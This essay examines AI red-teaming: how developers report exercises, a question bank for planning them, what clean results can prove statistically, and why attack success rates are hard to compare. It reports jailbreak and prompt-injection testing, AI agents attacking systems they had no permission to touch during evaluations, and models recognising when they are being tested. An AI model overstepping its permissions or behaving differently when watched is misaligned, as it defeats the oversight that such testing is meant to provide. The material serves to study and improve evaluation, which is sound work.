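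The premise about reporting was sound when the researchers wrote, because the six published accounts differed so much. Their figures now describe past practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described the red-teaming of their 2026 models, but such descriptions may not include examples of what went wrong. The federal requirement to report test results ended when the executive order did.

Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to research on jailbreaks had been muted. Some researchers had told OpenAI and Anthropic about weaknesses, most of which persisted. An exception was an attack by Nasr and colleagues, who got ChatGPT to reveal training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the researchers had published, 90 days after they first told the company. The delay alone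 proves little, because security researchers commonly give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

Feffer and colleagues feared that without clear follow-up, red-teaming could become a stamp of approval, with a company announcing that it had tested a model without saying what it found or fixed. That danger remains, but their description of follow-up fits some recent practice less well, such as OpenAI's reruns of old attacks against GPT-6 Astra.

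These premises are not enough to support the conclusion. Feffer and colleagues borrow the phrase "security theater" from debates about airport security, citing an article in *The Atlantic* about the agency that screens US air passengers. Showing that red-teaming is theater would require knowing how much it reduces risk, which the study didn't measure. The study shows that too little information is public for outsiders to tell. That is a good reason not to take a company's claim on trust, but it doesn't show whether the company's testing works.

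Few people had claimed that red-teaming deals with every risk, either. The executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times, but it also led NIST to seek advice on watermarking AI-generated content and on standards for AI development. The criticism applies better to the looser use of the word to reassure people. OpenAI, for instance, featured red-teaming prominently on the page announcing its video generator Sora in early 2024.

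### The concession about private testing

In the abstract of the version published in October 2024, Feffer and colleagues write that "industry may effectively apply red-teaming and other strategies behind closed doors". The claims they criticize as theater are those based on *public* definitions of red-teaming. They also say elsewhere that they based their conclusions on disclosed details, and that more may be happening inside companies than they know about.

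The concession was probably added in revision. The first version, which had four authors instead of five, appeared in January 2024, only weeks after NIST had asked for comments. The summary of that version in *Research paper* covers the six cases, the survey and the recommendations in some detail, but doesn't mention the NIST comments or any concession about private testing.

The concession is necessary because a study of public documents could not distinguish a company that runs excellent tests and fixes what it finds from one that runs poor tests and fixes nothing, if both publish much the same two paragraphs. The study also could not estimate how biased its sample is. Companies with good practices may be the most willing to describe them, which would make the industry look better than it is, or they may keep their most serious work secret, which would make it look worse.

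However, this concession gives companies little support. The word "may" indicates only a possibility, and the researchers had no evidence about unpublished tests, so the sentence doesn't show that any developer's private testing works.

### Replies and later criticism

*Research paper* calls red-teaming "primarily a vibe" and argues that it shouldn't be the basis for policy. This goes further than Feffer and colleagues, who believe existing evaluations are necessary but perhaps insufficient and want clearer guidelines for them.

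In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (first circulated as *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) agree that the public knows very little about red-teaming. They note that much of what it does know comes from the companies' promotional material, and that it is unclear how many of the problems testers find get fixed. All four work at Microsoft Research, but they state that the essay draws on no internal information or particular empirical study. It therefore supports the case made by Feffer and colleagues, whom it cites on security theater, with informed opinion rather than new evidence.

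The essay also contains a reason to doubt that red-teaming is mostly for show. Companies have strong financial motives to test seriously and make their products behave as intended. Business customers want chatbots that don't invent facts, and a company may have to pay when one does. Air Canada, for example, was held liable in 2024 for a false statement by its customer-service chatbot. The first developer to solve such problems could capture the market.

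But the same motives are weaker where the people harmed are not the customers, or where the company doesn't recognise the harm. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts, and these employees often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. They may have been sincere and still missed what people unlike themselves would have noticed. Red-teamers today may also have signed non-disclosure agreements, which could stop them from correcting their employer's public account.

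Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk, in generative AI, to a search for flaws in individual models. They want teams with a wider range of skills to examine the whole life of a system, including how users and their surroundings affect it. This is compatible with Feffer and colleagues' objection that the term "red-teaming" covers too much, because a company can use a broad term for a narrow test. Majumdar and colleagues' criticism also applies partly to the Carnegie Mellon study, which deals mainly with tests of models, although OpenAI, Mozilla and others had urged NIST to consider whole systems as well.

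Data & Society, a research institute, sees more value in the looseness of the practice. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, its report with the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, presents red-teaming as a flexible way to find many kinds of problem and involve more communities in overseeing AI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who moderated a discussion of the report, values the curiosity that red-teaming brings to "how best practices can go wrong". On this view, varied practice is partly a strength, because testers who all followed one procedure would tend to miss the same things.

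This is a fair objection to standardising how red teams attack, but a weak one to standardising what they report. Feffer and colleagues want reports to cover at least four things: the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did in response, and what other evaluations the system went through. A red team could report all four and still choose its own methods of attack.

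## How does the question bank structure a red-team exercise?

The question bank that Feffer and colleagues proposed has more than forty questions for organisers to consider before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. It is more detailed than a company report on cost, results and follow-up, which can leave out basic facts such as which version of the model the testers attacked.

More than half of the bank's questions concern the period before testing starts. The organisers' early choices limit what the exercise can find, and anyone who sets the goals after testing can fit them to the results.

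### Before the exercise

The first questions cover which version of the model organisers will test, including any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), which safeguards it already has, and what stage of development it has reached. The answers keep readers from attributing one system's results to another. For example, VentureBeat reports in a comparison of older models that Anthropic's defences stopped 96 per cent of prompt injections (attacks through planted instructions) in tests where the AI used tools. With extra safeguards, the figure was 99.4 per cent.

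If the model is already on the market, the organisers also state the conditions of its release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but the model reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). For those tasks, a test of the product would mostly show how Opus 4.8 responds, so learning what Opus 5.5 could do for a hacker would require testing it alone.

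The next questions deal with the threat model. Feffer and colleagues give examples of what an exercise might do: illustrate a few weaknesses (misspelled prompts that make a model unpredictable), search for a wide range of them (biased behaviour), or measure the risk of one in particular (a recipe for explosives). If the organisers state the scope in advance, nobody can easily present a few examples of weaknesses as the result of a wide search.

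However, these follow-up questions cover the breadth of the search, not the attacker. An organiser could answer all three without saying whether the model has to withstand a bored teenager or a well-funded criminal group. The question bank covers the attacker's means only in the second phase, whereas Sandia's red team profiled likely attackers before it looked for weaknesses.

Organisers then say which vulnerability they are looking for, how they identified it, why they prioritised it, and how much risk they would accept. Without these answers, a team can test what is easy or familiar and let readers assume it tested what was most dangerous.

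OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains one such choice. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a program must capture a hidden "flag". OpenAI then took the hardest of these problems and hid a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. Knowing why OpenAI chose this target also helps readers see how narrow the test is. The company designed it around a past incident and warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

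The question about acceptable risk is harder to answer. OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for some of its tests of biological knowledge. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, for instance, the threshold is 31 per cent, the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56 per cent. It exceeded the threshold on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology and keeps the corresponding safeguards in place. A developer can use such thresholds to decide when a model needs safeguards, but to state an acceptable risk, it would also have to say how often those safeguards may fail.

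These questions work better for finding a known danger than for open-ended exploration. A team looking for failures nobody has listed can't name them beforehand, but it can say where it will start and why.

The organisers also set criteria for success. They decide what they will compare the results with, and whether anyone could reconstruct or repeat the exercise. A company without such criteria can advertise any outcome, presenting few failures as proof of a safe model and many as proof of thorough testing.

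Even with a clear criterion, the result depends on how testers score the answers. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the threshold of 80 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. Because a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted refusals as correct, which was 90 per cent. OpenAI published both figures, so readers can see that the scoring rule determined whether Astra crossed the threshold.

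Repeating an exercise may require its exact wording. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges to see whether it would attack open-source software projects outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the task description did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 runs when the description ruled out internet access more explicitly. A team repeating the test from a rough summary could therefore get a result thirty times higher or lower.

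The last questions before testing concern the team. Organisers explain whom they included and why, how many members come from outside the company, what expertise they have, how diverse they are, what they may overlook, and what incentives they have to contribute. Without this information, a reader may conclude that a model is safe when the testers did not know how to find its flaws. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, left malicious programs untested.

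Feffer and colleagues think that organisers should define diversity in relation to the risk they are testing. A team looking for failures in a rare language needs people who speak it, however varied its members are in age and nationality. The researchers also noticed that none of their six cases had used a crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources. Such a crowd would have less reason to keep producing the easiest harmful answers, although it would still need experts to judge the dangerous ones.

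### During the exercise

For the testing phase, the question bank mainly covers whether the testers have the same means as a real adversary. Organisers record whether there is a time limit, how much computing power the testers have, and how these resources compare with an attacker's. A criminal may have months, far more than the 50 minutes a contestant had at DEF CON.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 15 times has a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance. OpenAI accounted for this in one of its jailbreak tests for Astra, in which automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns of conversation. It reported the results by number of attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

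Researchers make very different assumptions about what an attacker can do. In their survey, Feffer and colleagues found that many allowed the attacker only to send prompts and read the answers. Others assumed an attacker who could tamper with the training data, had enough computing power to search for strings of characters that get past the model's refusals, or could run copies of the model with and without its safety training. A model that withstands the first kind of attacker may fail against the others, so a result means little unless the testers say which kind they imitated.

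Organisers also record the instructions given to testers. Feffer and colleagues write that vague instructions avoid steering testers towards problems the organisers already have in mind, but may make the results less relevant to how people use the model. A later experiment by Feffer, Qian and colleagues supports asking for the instructions, because different wording changed the success rate of the same automated attacker.

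The remaining questions cover the testers' access to the model, the methods they may use and any automated tools. If the team uses AI for testing, the organisers say which tools they chose, why, and how the team will use them. These details help keep readers from misjudging how many problems the exercise found, since an automated attacker may mostly repeat one trick, as DeepMind's did.

### After the exercise

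Organisers first say what reports they will produce, who may read them, and when and why. Feffer and colleagues allow them to delay or withhold details, but say they should justify doing so. For example, a company could say that it is withholding a working jailbreak until it has fixed the weakness, and readers could judge whether that reason also covers everything else it left out.

The date of a report matters because developers may revise it. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and its change log had six entries by September 29. In one revision, OpenAI corrected health benchmark scores that were wrong because of a faulty configuration. In another, it expanded its warning that a test without observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

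The organisers then add up the time, computing power, money and expert help the exercise used, and compare the results with the criteria they set at the start. The question bank has no question about other evaluations of the same artifact, although Feffer and colleagues want every report to cover them. A team could therefore answer every question without mentioning that a benchmark had produced different results.

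The last questions are about mitigation. Organisers say what they propose to do about the failures, how they will check whether it works, who is in charge of it, and how those people will be held accountable. These questions guard against red-teaming becoming the stamp of approval that Feffer and colleagues feared.

OpenAI tested its fixes for Astra partly on unfamiliar attacks. Half of the jailbreak prompts in a fixed set came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, though OpenAI also chose this attacker.

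Giving someone a job title is not enough to make them accountable. Red teams can rarely block a release themselves, so an outsider could learn a good deal from a record of what the testers recommended and what the company did. Feffer and colleagues also found that most of the remedies proposed in published accounts involved more training, while others, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs or refusing to deploy it in certain settings, were rarely or never discussed.

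### Two system cards from September 2026

Feffer and colleagues wrote the question bank for people who run exercises, but readers can also use it to check what a developer has disclosed. The table below applies ten of its questions to the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The grades are the present author's.

OpenAI's grades rest mainly on its card's accounts of tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection, misaligned behaviour and biological knowledge. Anthropic's grades rest on its card's executive summary, the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and the Help Net Security article. A summary contains less detail than the full chapters, so the table can't show which company disclosed more.

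In the table, "not graded" means only that the material compared gives no basis for a grade. The table does not use the grade "unanswered", because establishing that an answer is missing would require searching the whole card and every document it relies on. VentureBeat put the card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at 153 pages. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic bases its overall assessment of misalignment risk on a separate document, its *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on redactions.

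| Question | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the testers examine? | Answered: the main model for jailbreaks; other versions for outside tests, including a near-final one for Apollo Research | Partly answered: the summary mentions a variant with reduced safety training for a test of covert influence campaigns |
| Which safeguards were switched on? | Answered: no production safeguards in the jailbreak tests; safeguards on in Gray Swan's prompt-injection test | Partly answered: no additional production safeguards in tests of the model as an agent |
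| What are the conditions of release? | Partly answered: monitoring whenever the model uses tools; stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk | Partly answered: Help Net Security reports the rerouting of most cybersecurity tasks and wider access for verified professionals |
| Which vulnerability did the testers look for? | Answered for Gray Swan's test: hidden instructions that lead to data theft, data destruction, system compromise or unauthorised payments | Partly answered: the summary names broad areas, including weapons, hacking and prompt injection |
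| Why did it take priority? | Partly answered: recent attacks by AI models on real software projects prompted the UK institute's test | Partly answered: the launch announcement mentions scenarios based on real incidents |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Partly answered: thresholds for biological capability, but none beside the prompt-injection result | Partly answered: categories for weapons capability, and a statement that Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak |
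| Could others repeat the exercise? | Partly answered: Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its own competitions, with results for up to 15 attempts | Not graded |
| Who took part? | Partly answered: the card names Gray Swan, Apollo Research and the UK institute | Partly answered: the announcement names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators |
| What time and access did testers have? | Partly answered: Apollo had three days, and could see the model's reasoning on two of them | Not graded |
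| How will the developer check its mitigations? | Answered for jailbreaks: tests with attackers not used in training | Partly answered: comparisons with Opus 5, including areas where results got worse |

The first difficulty in filling in such a table is that the question bank covers one exercise, while a system card may report dozens, so the same question can have several correct answers within one card. For example, Astra's jailbreak tests used a model without production safeguards, whereas Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested a version with safeguards. A developer would therefore need to answer the questions separately for each exercise, or at least for each one it cites as important evidence of safety.

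In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of prompt injections, which are attacks through instructions hidden in material such as a web page. The same card reports Gray Swan's estimate that an attacker using this method, with 15 attempts at each scenario, would succeed at least once 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repetition explains only part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The attacks or the scenarios probably differed too. A customer who wants to let an AI agent read incoming email needs to know more about both tests before deciding which result to rely on. The bank's questions about resources, methods and success criteria would help the customer get that information.

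The question about safeguards matters for interpreting an unfavourable result for Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports that, as an agent, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. Readers who overlook that the additional safeguards were off might conclude that the product is the least safe of the group. The product may do better with them on, but measuring the difference would require another test.

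Naming the outside testers also only partly answers the question about the team. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, and the UK institute have public reputations, so readers learn something from their names. But the names don't show how many people took part in a particular exercise, what they knew about the danger in question, or what they were likely to overlook.

### An untested starting point

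The bank's main advantage is that it exposes omissions with little extra work. An organiser usually knows which version the team tested, what instructions it had and how long it worked, so they can answer most of the questions without running new experiments. They can also publish many of the answers without helping attackers much. The questions may improve the exercise as well as the report if organisers use them early enough. For example, an organiser who has to list the team's blind spots may decide to recruit someone else to cover them.

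The bank is much less useful for judging the answers. It has no thresholds or scores. A company could describe its team as "diverse", its resources as "substantial" and its mitigations as "ongoing", and technically have answered every question. It could also give precise but false answers, and the bank has no procedure for checking them.

Feffer and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling the questions "not finalized guidelines" and inviting comments. They left refining and evaluating the bank to future research, along with developing rubrics for grading a red-team plan. Their study therefore contains no evidence that teams using the bank find more failures, or that readers of their reports make better decisions. The case for the bank rests on the omissions the researchers saw in published exercises.

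To turn the bank into a reporting template, somebody would have to decide which questions are compulsory and what counts as an adequate answer. For the question about time, "a limited period" is too vague for a reader to compare one exercise with another, so a template could require the number of days and the type of access, as in "three days, two of them with access to the model's reasoning". It could also require a common measure of success, which the bank does not. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's results even though the companies had used different metrics and methods of attack. If both companies had answered every question in the bank, readers would have understood these differences better, but the numbers would still not have been comparable.

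A template would also need questions that the bank lacks. One is who decides whether an answer is harmful, and how often those judges agree. The reviewers of Anthropic's crowdworker conversations often disagreed, which can change a success rate even when the attacks stay the same. Another is which serious risks the team knowingly left untested. Feffer and colleagues recommend elsewhere in their study that reports identify these risks, but the bank has no direct question about them.

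A third gap is that an organiser can answer every question in the bank without saying whether the model recognised that it was being tested. This has become more important since 2024, because models now often do. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, found that Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. That awareness is the main reason to doubt the low rates of misbehaviour Apollo saw. Given the awareness and its short testing period, Apollo believed that those rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

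## What can a red-team result prove?

If a red team gets a chatbot to give advice that really is dangerous, and the attack works again when repeated, the team has proved that the chatbot can fail in this way. A single case is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

A red team that finds no failure proves much less than one that finds a failure. The system may be safe, but the team may have looked in the wrong places or stopped too early. In 2022 Anthropic's crowdworkers got no malicious programs out of the company's models, probably because none of them asked for one. How much a clean result proves depends on how the team searched, and for simple searches anyone can calculate it.

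### No failures in 520 trials

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone sends it a certain kind of request. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the outcome of another. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could be before a clean run becomes very unlikely, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve:

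- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

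AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate of 3/520, or about 0.58 per cent. The exact figure is 0.57 per cent, or one failure in 174 requests. This is reassuring if the concern was that a chatbot might insult one user in fifty.

A clean result is much less reassuring about a rare but serious failure. A system that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 uses will do so about 100 times in ten million uses, yet 520 trials would show no failures 99.5 per cent of the time. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Ten million uses is also a modest number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that models in use process billions of queries a day.

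### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur's paper uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change someone's opinion of a model. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence that the model is acceptable.

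Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 trials, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all 520 trials, while the acceptable model has a 7.4 per cent chance. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should therefore put the chance that it is unsafe at about 7 per cent after a clean result. If the unsafe model fails once in 100,000 trials, both models will almost certainly pass all 520, so a clean result is almost no evidence of which one was tested.

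| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

These figures depend partly on assuming that an acceptable model still fails half as often. If the acceptable model never fails, a clean result is stronger evidence, and the ratio at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 drops from 0.77 to 0.59. At 1 in 100,000 the ratio is still 0.995, so the conclusion about rare failures holds under both assumptions.

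Kaur also claims that at a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but the claim is easy to misread because at that rate both results are evidence that the model is safe. In 520 trials, the unsafe model should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than we would expect from either. This way of counting suits failures that people can tolerate occasionally, such as a rude answer. For a type of failure that an acceptable model must never produce, one confirmed case is enough to show that the model is unacceptable.

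The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, Kaur, at APIsec Research Labs. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary, and the main figures are easy to reproduce from the formula. The failure rates are less certain because they are assumptions, with few published measurements to support them. Nobody knows whether a particular model would help with a biological weapon once in a thousand requests or once in a million, so nobody can say which row of the table applies.

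### Searches that can tell unsafe models from safe ones

Red teams can also adapt their prompts to the model's answers, and a skilled attacker who does so may find failures in a day that 100,000 fixed prompts would miss. Kaur's formula still applies to adaptive attacks if we replace the failure rates with the chances that the whole attack succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one.

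Suppose a team would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break the model it is testing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. That one unsuccessful campaign is about as strong evidence as 4,400 clean trials with fixed prompts when the unsafe model fails once in 1,000. Now suppose the team would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. The ratio is then 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and even five unsuccessful campaigns would be weaker evidence than one by the first team. If a team breaks both kinds equally often, its failure to break a model is no evidence of which kind it tested.

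Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the point. If a company says that its attackers succeeded 90 per cent of the time against weak models and failed against its new one, readers still need to know how often the same attackers succeed against models that are good enough.

To measure how well a test catches unsafe models, testers need a positive control, a model they already know can produce the harmful behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. OpenAI's cybersecurity test with a second hidden flag came close to having a control. The older GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the forbidden system, which showed that the test could provoke the behaviour and made Astra's clean result stronger evidence than it would have been alone. Measuring how well a test recognises acceptable models is harder, because testers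 must first agree on which models are acceptable.

### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, and red-teaming often violates that assumption. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, has run one campaign rather than 100 trials. Counting the messages separately would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

Fixed prompts can have the same problem, because they often include many versions of one request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of just 0.1, the prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from about 0.6 per cent to about 2 per cent.

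Readers can rarely make this correction themselves. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2 as an example. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response. Readers therefore can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

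Testers can also get more information from each prompt. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful answer instead of just recording whether it did. A prompt that produces one once in 10,000 tries can look as safe in an ordinary test as one that does so once in a billion, but its probability is higher. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended the trend to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

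This method improves on counting failures, but it assumes that future requests will resemble the test prompts, and the researchers tested it on attackers who did not adapt. In a broader set of tests, it underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Most of the experiments also used the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, which a tester with black-box access may not be able to see.

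### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

When testers do find failures, they usually report an attack success rate, which readers then compare with another model's rate. Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often have little basis. They hold that two rates can be compared only if both measure the same thing and measure it accurately.

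A difference in the number of attempts is enough to violate the first condition. A request that has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. One exercise could therefore report 1 per cent and another 63 per cent for the same request and model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of this kind. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack, which varies the settings for how a model chooses its words, succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2. A rival attack, which adds a computer-generated string to the request, succeeded on 31 per cent. But Huang and colleagues had taken one answer per request for the rival attack and 392 for their own, from which a program picked the most harmful-looking. With 392 attempts, even a request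 with a 1 per cent chance of success each time will succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better.

The Microsoft researchers also tried sending harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times at a high randomness setting, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88 per cent on this model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies judged answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable either, but they suggest that repetition may account for much of the success of sophisticated attacks.

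Readers can't work out the success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one attempt alone. If every request has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 63 per cent will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the average for one attempt is also 1 per cent, but the rate is still 1 per cent after 100 attempts. Readers don't have to guess if the developer publishes results for several numbers of attempts.

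Even with equal numbers of attempts, a high success rate is poor evidence that a model is dangerous if the requests don't clearly call for harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 requests labeled harmful in the study of 17 jailbreaks. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a chatbot could answer without breaking any reasonable rule. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly called for an answer that would violate OpenAI's policy.

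The judge, whether a person or a program, may also make different mistakes with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. If the judge mostly misses harmful answers from one system and mostly raises false alarms about the other, it can report harmful-answer rates of 46 and 60 per cent for two equally safe systems. Other researchers noticed a similar problem in practice, when their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models.

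When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, it will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful answer.

Comparisons within a single exercise are safer. Gray Swan's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, for instance, at least assumed the same number of attempts against each. These problems also don't affect a red team's ability to show that a failure exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues expressly exempt that use from their criticism.

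### From the test to the world

Even an accurate rate describes only the test that produced it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

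Whether a model's dangerous answers in a test would lead to harm in the world also depends on whether a person can act on them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The companies' models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so refusals by those filters can't explain the results.

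Four of the people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). The models therefore gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome, although they had scored well on written biology tests.

However, this is also a null result, and a weak one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

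Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the group without, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing that few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

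Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also outscored the experts, who had worked without AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

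The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the two studies as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success. More specific explanations come from the laboratory trial, where the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a novice may not recognise. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for help, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

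A model's score on a biology test is therefore a poor measure of what a novice could do with it. OpenAI's decision to keep its strictest biological safeguards on Astra because of such scores is still a reasonable precaution, since the scores show what knowledge the model could supply. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested date from mid-2025. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may get better at getting help from them. No similar laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

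### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also differ from behaviour in real use if a model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. More trials would not solve this problem, because even a million clean results would only show how the model behaves in tests.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records from tests and real use and asked which were which. A model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

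This shows that models have the ability, but not whether they use it unprompted. One way to find out is to look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research found them in half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Such remarks are much rarer in other tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

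A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found in each a signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers did contain one.

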